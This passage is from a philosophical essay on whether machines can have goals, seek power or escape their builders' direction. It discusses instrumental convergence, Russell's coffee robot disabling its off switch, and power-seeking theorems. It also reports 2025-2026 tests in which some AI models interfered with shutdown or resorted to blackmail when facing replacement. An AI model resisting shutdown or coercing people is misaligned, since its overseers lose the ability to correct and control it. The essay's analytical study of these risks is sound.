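Jaeger makes the most developed case for premise 2. He draws three contrasts between organisms and algorithms, by which he means any procedure a computer can run.

Organisms produce themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins take on their working shapes only in the tightly regulated fluid inside the cell. A membrane, made of the cell's own fats and proteins, maintains that fluid by controlling what passes in and out. Each of these processes depends on the others. A candle flame also keeps its form while matter and energy flow through it, but it does not make its own wick. Jaeger accepts that people can simulate self-producing processes on a computer, and says researchers have done so for decades. Current AI models do not work this way, however large they are. He also cites mathematical arguments that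 any simulation of self-production would be incomplete.

Organisms and machines also differ in embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the two can't be separated. DNA holds the code for enzymes, and the cell needs those same enzymes to read DNA. The DNA sequence also doesn't specify how a protein folds, which depends on the physical conditions in the cell. Jaeger argues that putting a program into a robot doesn't remove this difference, because engineers still have to supply the sensors, the motors, and the rules that turn a camera's signal into data and data into movement.

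Finally, Jaeger says that organisms live in a large world and algorithms in a small one, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world every problem is already defined, as in chess, where the rules fix the legal moves and what counts as winning. In a large world information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and an organism first has to work out which problem it faces. Jaeger again uses the example of a bacterium, which can tell nutrients from toxins.

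The contrast between worlds is the weakest of the three. A single bacterium can detect only the chemicals its receptors respond to, and it can do little to extend that list. Its world looks about as limited as that of a robot with a fixed set of sensors. Jaeger would reply that the bacterium made its receptors itself, and that evolution fitted them to its needs. That is true, but the reply relies on self-manufacture. Embodiment also matters to his argument mainly because it is how a cell makes itself. So his case depends on whether something must make itself to have goals of its own.

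### Goals that come from outside

Jaeger writes that people always impose an algorithm's goals from outside. But we did not choose our basic goals either. Natural selection gave us hunger, fear and an interest in sex. If a goal with an outside origin can never belong to the system that pursues it, then these goals don't belong to us.

A defender can answer that evolution had no purposes and so imposed none on us, whereas a programmer has purposes and builds the machine to serve them. But suppose a laboratory assembles a bacterium from chemicals and chooses its genes so that it feeds on spilled oil. Like any other bacterium, it has to feed to stay alive, so on the self-maintenance account it is an agent, even though people built it for a job. Jaeger seems committed to accepting this, because for him agency depends on how a system is organised now. He also predicts that if anyone creates artificial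 general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

In that case, being assembled by people does not rule out agency, even on the account most favourable to premise 2. Jaeger could reply that the bacterium is not a machine, since he defines machines as mechanisms whose purpose is imposed by an external agent and says that the goals of organisms arise within them. But if "machine" excludes anything with its own goals, premise 2 is true by definition, and we would have to settle whether a new device was an agent before we could call it a machine.

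A goal can also belong to a system in a weaker sense. A child raised to be honest may become an honest adult, and the honesty is then hers because her own values now guide what she does. A trained AI model might have goals in a similar sense if something inside it keeps steering its behaviour toward a result after training ends. The comparison is imperfect because the adult can think about her upbringing and reject part of it. Ward counts this kind of self-reflection among the conditions for being a person, and knew of no research that had tested AI systems for it.

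Suppose a robot could drive to a charging point when its battery ran low, order spare parts and fit them. It would still fall well short of Jaeger's standard, because people would make the parts and would have programmed it to keep its battery full. Jaeger thinks a machine would need a kind of computing that gives rise to intrinsic goals, no strict division between software and hardware, and materials that it could reshape far more freely than any we have. He calls chips modelled on nerve cells a tiny first step, and he doubts that anyone will solve these problems soon, "if they can be overcome at all".

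This is a forecast about engineering. If a robot did meet the requirements, Jaeger would have no grounds for denying that it was an agent, since he has already said that composition is not what matters. It is also unclear how complete the self-maintenance has to be. People can't make their own vitamin C, and a patient with a pacemaker depends on a manufactured device for her heartbeat, but we don't think of either as less of an agent.

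### Landgrebe and Smith on the will

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines can have wills, but for different reasons. In short, they argue that AI consists of algorithms, algorithms are applied mathematics, and mathematics can't want or intend anything (summary of *Where this is no will there is no way*, an interview about their book; Thomson 2023). As it stands, this argument would also rule out things that machines can do. An algorithm on paper can't want anything, but it can't open a door either, and a machine running the algorithm can open one. List locates agency in the whole working system, not in the computer or the code, just as we say that a person makes a choice, not that a brain does.

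Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is that no one can engineer the equal of a system that mathematics cannot fully model. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) applies this argument to will and consciousness as well as intelligence. They use "complex system" to mean one that keeps changing its own patterns of behaviour and that no one can isolate from its surroundings for study. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which discusses the first edition of their book, gives an example that supports them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped every connection between them, but they still can't model how the worm behaves.

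Part of the difficulty is that averages can mislead. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average result of a round is a gain of 5 percent:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a player who wins once and loses once turns $100 into $90. Over a long run of play, the typical change per round is

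√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 percent. The average across all players keeps rising only because a few become enormously rich, while almost everyone else heads toward zero. Mathematicians call a process non-ergodic when following one case over time gives a different answer from averaging over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so that a program fitted to past behaviour has no guarantee of matching what people do next.

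Critics reply that the brain is a physical system, and that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, according to a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed. Landgrebe and Smith answer this well by pointing out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the forces acting on them. The simulation would then produce only one possible course of one brain's history. But they also say they do not claim that such a system would be uncomputable once its workings were known, so their "never" is about what people can find out.

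That makes the argument weaker against premise 2's opponents than it first appears, because builders may not need a theory of the will to produce something that has one. Evolution produced the human will without any theory. Engineers don't write down a language model's equations either. Training produces them, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves call the result "implicit" mathematics. They can reply that these equations still only fit a sample of past text, which is a reason to doubt that a machine will ever reproduce a human will accurately. But that isn't a reason to think a machine can have no aims at all, since bacteria and companies have aims without reproducing a human will.

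The Astral Codex Ten reviewer points out that people often build complex systems they don't understand. If the mathematics of complexity really is beyond us, this might show that nobody can guarantee the safety of an intelligent machine, while leaving open whether someone can build one.

### Test scores

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper also responds to the claim that AI models' rising test scores have refuted their argument. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems on which the best models scored close to 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference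 answers, probably because those answers were in the training data.

The audit shows that the scores are unreliable, but not that they are all too high, because a model can score too well if it has seen the answers and too poorly if the test rejects its correct solutions. When a later test using private commercial code came out, the leading models at the time scored about 23 percent, though Landgrebe and Smith concede that its tasks were also longer and harder. They also concede that language models are very effective in programming if someone reviews their work carefully.

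None of this has much to do with having a will. A perfect score wouldn't show that a program wants anything, and a bacterium has an intrinsic goal though it couldn't pass any test. New capabilities therefore don't affect Jaeger's claim about self-manufacture, but they do bear on his claim about small worlds. He wrote in 2023 that algorithms cannot compete with people where a problem is ill-defined or the information is ambiguous. Finding out why a website has stopped working is roughly that kind of problem, because no one has listed the possible causes beforehand. If AI agents can do such work, even with a person checking it, then either their world is not as small as Jaeger thought or living in a small world limits them less than he thought.

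### The agency that domination needs

Premise 2 is strongest when agency means self-maintenance, since no current machine makes itself as a cell does. But premise 3 must use "agency" in the same sense, which makes it implausible. A company can dominate its workers without having a metabolism, and a bacterium has intrinsic goals but dominates no one. Pettit's conditions for a dominator are closer to the intentional-action account, and whether AI agents count as agents on that account is still disputed.

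Some experiments bear on Pettit's requirement of self-knowledge. In one that Ward describes, researchers trained language models to make risky decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk-taking as a trait. The models could afterwards describe themselves as inclined to take risks. In other studies, models could predict which questions they would be able to answer. When researchers asked models for plain facts about themselves, such as when their training data ended, the models did better than chance but much worse than people. As Ward describes them, none of these experiments tested whether a model can recognise what it is in a position to do to somebody else, which is the knowledge Pettit's dominator must have.

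## Whether a machine must want power in order to gain it

Coups and conquests usually begin with people who want to rule, so it is natural to assume that a machine would have to want power to gain it. Some sceptics hold that machines can't want anything. Others accept that machines may have goals of a sort but see no reason those goals would include power.

### Searle on motives

In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, an October 2014 essay in The New York Review of Books, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that machines cannot want anything. The essay reviewed two books, including *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. In Searle's well-known earlier thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching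 shapes. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form alone.

In the review, Searle applied the same idea to motives. He argued that a superintelligence that set out to destroy us would need a malicious motive, that only a conscious being can really have one, and that computers are not conscious. Engineers can design a computer to behave as if it had beliefs and desires, but this doesn't give it any. Searle concluded that there is no real danger of computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves". He accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but the motive would then be the programmer's.

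Ned O'Gorman explains the underlying distinction in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Mountains exist whatever anyone thinks of them, whereas money exists only because people treat certain things as money. Searle puts a machine's computation in the same category as money. He holds that the electrical changes in a chip are real, but that they count as adding or playing chess only because people interpret them that way. Even if he is right, the effects of those changes don't depend on anyone's interpretation. If a chip operates the gates of a dam, the gates open or shut whatever people think the chip is doing.

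### Harm without malice

Bill Hibbard (2014) made a similar point in a short reply, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. He argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. Searle had conceded that nobody needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or drive a car. Hibbard pointed out that such computers can also hurt people, which is why Google worked hard on the safety of its self-driving cars. He thought a computer that ran the whole world economy would be much more dangerous. He also described a machine that works for people's approval and finds that it can get more of it by changing the people, which would require no ill will toward anyone.

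Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, because it was not conscious of playing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which positions the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, but would hardly care whether it deserves to be called a chess player. Similarly, hikers can predict what a bear will do without settling whether bears are conscious.

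MIRI also points out that Bostrom's book takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. As a real-life example of harm without malice, MIRI cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes.

A defender of Searle could rightly say that Knight Capital suffered an accident, since the faulty program wasn't trying to keep trading while its owners tried to stop it. But a system can work around obstacles without being conscious. If Kasparov blocked one line of attack, Deep Blue searched for another. A machine equally good at getting around obstacles outside chess would be hard to stop, even if Searle is right that it would want nothing. It would not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because it would have no desires, but people could still lose practical control to it.

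Searle anticipated the objection about behaviour. A commenter in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* looked up his answer and found that it rested on comparing human thought with a laptop's spell-checker. The comparison makes it plausible that a spell-checker has no psychology, but it doesn't rule out a computer that could pursue a goal in the sense Bostrom's warning requires.

### The missing drive to dominate

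Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, rejects the warning as Searle does, but disagrees with him about purpose. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* explains purpose as a kind of control, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between how things are and a goal state. On this account machines can have purposes, so Pinker cannot use premise 2 to rule out machine dominance. He argues instead that people confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Because natural selection is competitive, it joined human intelligence to a wish to beat rivals and collect resources, but engineers do not have to build that wish into an intelligent machine.

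LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. They also cite intelligent animals that show little interest in ruling others, such as female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans, which are mostly solitary. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. According to *The Selfish Machine*, this view implies that people might have reason to fear intelligent aliens, which would have evolved, but not an intelligence that people had built.

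The animal examples support the claim that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. They are weaker evidence about whether a machine could gain power for some other reason. Argentine ants displace native ants without any interest in rank, and people have taken land from many animals to grow wheat.

### Means that serve many ends

Bostrom (2012) himself agrees that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it. His orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, and its designers would not have to give it any interest in its own survival.

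He then argues that such a machine could still have reasons to survive, because it can count more sand if it is still running next year. The same is true of a machine that calculates digits of pi or makes paperclips. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt some of the same intermediate goals. These include keeping their present goals, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

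The idea came largely from two papers that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. He wrote of "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. He notes that filing taxes may serve many of the goals that people in modern societies have, since it prevents trouble that would interfere with those goals, but one would not normally say that people have a drive to do it.

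LeCun and Zador's article led to an argument on this point among several well-known researchers, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which can prevent a person nearby from switching it off. He said the robot's best plan must include doing so, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead."

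Suppose the robot's objective gives 100 points for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is one chance in a thousand that someone will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 99.9 points. Disabling the switch first loses no points and raises the expected score to 100. The difference is tiny, but nothing in the objective counts against disabling the switch, so a perfect optimiser does it.

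LeCun replied that designers would include safeguards in the objective, as they put brakes in cars. His reply also holds in the numerical example. If the objective takes away a single point for touching the switch, disabling it leaves the robot with 99 points, so the robot doesn't touch it. He added that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that people could build a second machine to stop any machine that went wrong. Zador argued that attacking people would be risky for a robot if they could fight back, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

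Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people want to avoid. In the numerical example, a penalty for touching the switch would not stop the robot from locking the door to the room where the person is. Safeguards therefore depend on how well designers can anticipate the ways around them. Russell thought they would often fail, and mentioned that Facebook had optimised for clicks before giving this up. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that companies notice such mistakes and correct them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, tried to summarise the exchange. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1 percent risk.

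Pinker considers it self-refuting to imagine a machine that can rewire brains but cannot tell what its users meant. He argues that a machine asked to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level would understand that people did not want it to flood a town, because weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. This makes misunderstanding less likely. But Pinker himself insists that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," so a machine could understand what its users meant and still pursue something else.

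### Three outcomes against one

The coffee robot is a single example with an objective that Russell chose. Showing that such behaviour is common requires looking at many possible objectives. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

A simplified case conveys the main idea. A robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it enters a room and stays there for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall with three more rooms and can settle in whichever it likes. Someone gives each of the four rooms a value, drawing the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability. The robot then goes to the room with the highest value. Each room has the same chance of being the best, so

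chance that right is best = ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¾

If the room on the left stands for being switched off and the other three stand for things the robot could do while on, the robot will avoid being switched off three times in four. Staying on leads to three of the four outcomes, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The robot has no preference for survival as such, because the value of being switched off came from the same distribution as the others. If staying on led to 100 outcomes, the chance would rise to 100 in 101, or about 99 percent.

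Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, which describe a world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of behaving that collects the most reward possible. They define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it across many reward functions. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end is worth ½ on average. A choice between two lasting outcomes is worth ⅔, because the better of two draws tends to be higher than a single draw. A choice among three is worth ¾, an average reward that happens to equal the probability in the example.

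This argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which real systems may not do. It also assumes that the agent gives weight to future rewards. If only the next state counts, the number of rooms beyond the hall makes no difference, and left and right are equally likely to be best when rewards are identically distributed. In the example, the robot must also be able to walk through the hall without a penalty.

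The choice of distribution also matters. If the three rooms on the right always have the same value as one another, there are only two values to compare, and right is best only half the time. If whoever sets the values always ranks the room on the left highest, right is never best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power depends on the distribution, and that under some distributions even a dead end has the most power.

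They deal with this partly by counting rearrangements of the same rewards. Four different values, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The highest value is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in the other 18, so going right is best in three-quarters of the assignments, whatever the four values are. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves that avoiding the dead end is best in at least three-quarters of cases in a small environment that Turner and colleagues had used, where the earlier proof had guaranteed only half. The paper also suggests that dying at once in the video game Pac-Man would be best for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

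This is an answer to Pinker and LeCun, since self-preserving behaviour arises without an evolved drive. But counting rearrangements measures how many objectives favour staying on, not how likely anyone is to build a machine with one of them. Turner and colleagues say they make no claims about when AI systems might plausibly seek power on a large scale.

### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the argument shows much less than it is meant to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and works out what she would be likely to do.

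Gallow begins by pointing out that something may be useful to have without being sensible to pursue, though people often confuse the two. He says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources would make the person wait. One could reply that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires.

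Gallow also draws Sia's desires from a wider range. In the junction example, the robot cares only about which room it ends up in. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues study decisions of this kind, in which outcomes are described without saying how the agent reached them. He thinks real decisions are different, because an agent can care about everything that happens, including its own actions. Sia might prefer to go on calculating pi without interruption, even if she could calculate far more digits after taking over the world's computers. If her desires cover all such details and are drawn without favouring any, then in any one-off choice between two acts she is equally likely to prefer either one.

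With three or more acts, a small bias appears. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If the possible outcomes of an act have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of the act's likely value to her is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

An act with one certain outcome gives 1, while an act with four equally likely outcomes gives √(4 × 1/16) = ½. The uncertain act averages over good and bad outcomes, so its expected value is usually near the middle. The certain act is more often either the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in this way have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 percent of being the best option, which is close to even. The bias doesn't clearly favour survival either. Gallow writes that if Sia is an unpredictable newcomer, her staying alive may leave more to chance than her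 death.

Gallow finds that when one decision leads to another, Sia is biased toward acts that give her more choices later. This is close to the result about the junction, so he partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. But having more choices later is not the same as gaining power, though the two may overlap. Leaving a contract unsigned, for example, keeps choices open but is not a bid for power. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires as they are, but none toward the other items on Bostrom's list. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

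*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. This need not contradict Gallow, who finds a tendency rather than a requirement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent may want power without wanting much of it. They observe that a state seeks power but doesn't necessarily try to wipe out every competitor, partly because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

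The mathematics shows that a machine can seek power without wanting it for its own sake, and Gallow accepts this too. Whether machines will probably seek power is not settled by this result, because how often other goals lead them to do so depends on what those goals are and what situations the machines are in.

### What training changes

Companies don't choose their machines' goals at random. Gallow mentions but sets aside the possibility that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any other particular thing. If so, the tasks people actually set are a better guide to what a system will want than a count of possible goals.

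How much use a system has for extra resources depends on its task. Translating a letter takes seconds and requires little beyond what the system already has. Money, computing power and staying in operation all help a system run a business for a year. Customers also want a system that keeps trying when something goes wrong. However, developers can train a system to stop when asked, so that being switched off ranks highly among its options. Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. A model trained on human writing, which contains many accounts of people clinging to life, might copy that behaviour even though it has no evolved drive to survive.

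Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. The theory therefore no longer assumes a perfect optimiser, but it still doesn't predict which goals a particular round of training will produce. Gallow ends his introduction by calling for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

In tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes interfered with a shutdown and continued their task. Others stopped as instructed, and a change in wording could greatly alter the same model's behaviour. Palisade Research, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that a few models interfered even when told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the same year that models from several developers sometimes turned to blackmail in an invented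 workplace where they faced replacement. Researchers set up these artificial situations to see whether such behaviour would occur, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that unclear instructions could explain the shutdown results. The models were told both to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which should come first. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they examined complied. Palisade also found that clearer instructions often reduced the interference, though some models still interfered. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it.

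If the ambiguity explanation is right, then, as Pinker and LeCun would expect, the tests are poor evidence that these models have anything like a survival instinct. But they still support Russell's point, because a model that interferes with a shutdown after ranking its task above being stopped does what the coffee robot does. The person trying to stop it has the same problem whether or not it wants to survive.

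## Whether machines do only what their builders direct

A defender of the five-premise argument can accept the results of every shutdown test and still hold that people were in charge throughout, because engineers trained the models and researchers invented the situations and wrote the instructions. Premise 4 applies roughly the same idea to everything a machine does, and that idea is about a century older than the electronic computer.

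### Lovelace and Turing

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace wrote in her notes on it, published in 1843, that the engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Mark Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, treats this remark as the basis of our understanding of computers in *No Ghost in the Machine*. He reads it as claiming both that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do and that it can do all of that. He regards a program as stored human thought, and he uses the second claim to explain why computers keep doing things that look like thinking. People keep finding new procedures for useful tasks, and computers carry them out very quickly and without getting bored.

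Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, answered Lovelace in a 1950 essay. He thought the machines she knew about gave her no reason to expect originality, but that other machines might still have it. He rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked something out carelessly. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He also thought people underrated machines because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Later he described a machine that would learn somewhat as a child does, and predicted that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

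Halpern replies that surprise depends on what the audience expects. If a magician promises to make an elephant vanish and it is still there when the curtain opens, people will be more surprised than if the trick had worked. This is a fair criticism of treating surprise as a sign of thought, but premise 4 is about the builder, and surprise does indicate what a builder knows. A programmer can correctly direct a machine to print the millionth prime number without knowing beforehand that it will print 15,485,863.

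### How Samuel's program changed its own weights

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a more interesting case than the prime numbers because it changed how it played. Like other checkers machines of the 1950s, it scored positions by adding up weighted features. Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) how the program could find the weights itself.

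The program usually looked at least three moves ahead. It scored the positions it might reach and then worked backwards, assuming that it would pick the best move for itself at each of its turns and that its opponent would pick the worst one for it. This produced a score for the present position that took account of what was likely to follow. The program compared that score with the one it had given the game a move earlier, without looking ahead:

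difference = later score − earlier score

Suppose the earlier score was 4 and the later one is 9. The difference of 5 suggests that the earlier position was better than its score indicated, so the features that counted in its favour should probably have had more weight, and those that counted against it less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these differences and set the weights from that record. A feature whose record was three times as strong as another's received eight times the weight.

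The program also chose which features to use. Samuel gave it a list of 38, and it used 16 of them at a time. After each move it put a mark against the feature with the weakest record. A feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the feature at the front replaced it.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights throughout each game. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. After Alpha had lost a few times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had reached a way of playing that small changes could not improve.

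The early results were erratic. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost the top place and later came back with the opposite sign, so the program now counted a former advantage as a disadvantage. By the end, people called it a better-than-average player, though it still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one.

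Samuel's program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as good, and he did not let learning change this rule. If he had reversed the sign, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which players try to get rid of their pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. In a footnote, he gave another reason for fixing the rule. The program learned by bringing its earlier scores into line with its later ones. Without the fixed rule, it could have made them agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes, and still been useless at checkers.

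### The exchange in *Science*

In the journal *Science* in May 1960, Wiener cited checkers machines that learn as evidence that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. Because these machines could learn to beat their own programmers, he concluded that they were no longer under their makers' "completely effective control." Opponents found the machines' tactics original, and Wiener saw originality even in their weights. He also observed that designers who program this way lack an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

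Wiener's main concern was that governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Engineers would have to train such a machine on war games, because too few people would survive real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

Samuel replied in September. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put into it, except when it occasionally malfunctions. He said its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" according to rules the programmer set. He accepted that a program might one day change those rules too, or that one machine might design another, but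 insisted that someone would first have to tell the machine how. He thought anyone who disagreed believed either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

Samuel had good reason to feel in control of his program. He had written the list of features and the procedure for changing the weights, and he had fixed the value of pieces. When the first series of games went badly, he changed the procedure. Among other changes, he made the program bring in a new feature every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights in some games.

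Wiener could point out that the final weights were not in Samuel's instructions. Samuel could not have put them there because, as he wrote, the right weights were unknown at the start. He also wrote that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it within eight or ten hours.

Samuel's reply therefore depends on the word "derived". The weights came from his rules and the games the program played, but that doesn't mean he intended them. Suppose a homeowner sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and someone lights a fire in the same room. The heating shuts off and the bedrooms get cold. This results from the homeowner's setting, even though nobody intended it.

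Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory human will also leaves out the possibility that a machine follows its rules exactly while nobody knows what the rules will produce. Wiener did not need to claim that his missile computer would have a will of its own, and his example assumes that people would supply its purpose. The two men disagreed less than they seemed to, because a program could lack a will, as Samuel held, and still not be fully under its maker's control, as Wiener held.

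### What "directed" can mean

Premise 4 has the same difficulty, because "direct" can mean at least four things. It can mean that a builder causes a machine to exist, chooses the target of its training, foresees how it will behave, or can correct it. All four usually hold for a short program written as rules, which may be why one word seems enough. Weizenbaum, for example, wrote the rules of ELIZA, could work out what it would print in reply to a given sentence, and could change the reply by changing a rule.

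A builder can train a machine without directing everything it does. The builder chooses a target, such as winning games or matching a set of sample answers, but many different settings of the model's numbers may meet it equally well and lead to different behaviour in other situations. The target doesn't determine which of these settings training produces, so the builder has to test the machine to find out how it behaves. To correct it afterwards, the builder must notice that something is wrong, know what to change, and still have access to the machine.

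Causing something to exist gives very little control over it. A shipyard helps cause everything a ship does at sea, but it doesn't choose the ship's course. Choosing a machine's target is more like directing it in the ordinary sense. A general who tells an army to take a bridge directs the army without planning every soldier's steps. But this works only if the soldiers are trying to take the bridge and the general finds out when they aren't. Samuel chose his checkers program's target and could change the program whenever he liked, though he could not foresee its weights. His confidence was reasonable in 1960 because a checkers program in an IBM machine room was easy to correct.

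Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argues that a computer can make decisions even when a person uses it to make them. He says that those who deny this confuse the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which depends on having the authority and being in the right position. American voters use a president to make certain decisions, and the president still makes them. Moor thought that Samuel's program made decisions in a full sense, because it found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one. He did not think it had to do this consciously, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

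Rehak, who requires a conscious moment of decision, would reject this use of the word. But Moor's conclusion does not depend on it: "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control." Voters choose a president without knowing most of what the president will do, and their main protection is that they can choose someone else later. Having chosen the person or machine that holds power gives people little protection if nobody can take that power back.

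Halpern describes a 1984 Senate hearing at which officials from President Reagan's administration discussed a proposed system of orbiting lasers that would disable Soviet missiles soon after launch. The system might have to act so quickly that the president would need to leave the decision to a computer. Several senators were outraged, and one suggested running the film robot R2-D2 for president. Halpern thinks both sides misdescribed the plan, because the president would still be giving the order, but in advance and through a program instead of by word of mouth.

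That reasonably answers whose order it would be, but it leaves out what the president would lose by giving the order early. A president who gives the order in person can ask whether the warning might be a mistake, while one who gave it years earlier through a program has to rely on someone having anticipated that particular mistake. Halpern himself writes that users of such a system could not be expected to correct the designers' oversights in the heat of battle.

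He also compares the computer to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories, who is a marvel but still Bertie Wooster's servant. The comparison doesn't help his case much, because Jeeves usually gets his way, on matters from Bertie's clothes to his engagements. Although Bertie hired Jeeves and can give him orders, Bertie seldom controls how things turn out.

### When learned behaviour differs from the target

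A well-known experiment with a simple video game showed that a builder can choose a machine's goal and still get behavior that doesn't serve it. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies, and finishes by collecting a coin. The layout varies between games, but the coin is normally at the far right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system on these levels, rewarding it only for getting the coin. When they then put the coin in other places, the system still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

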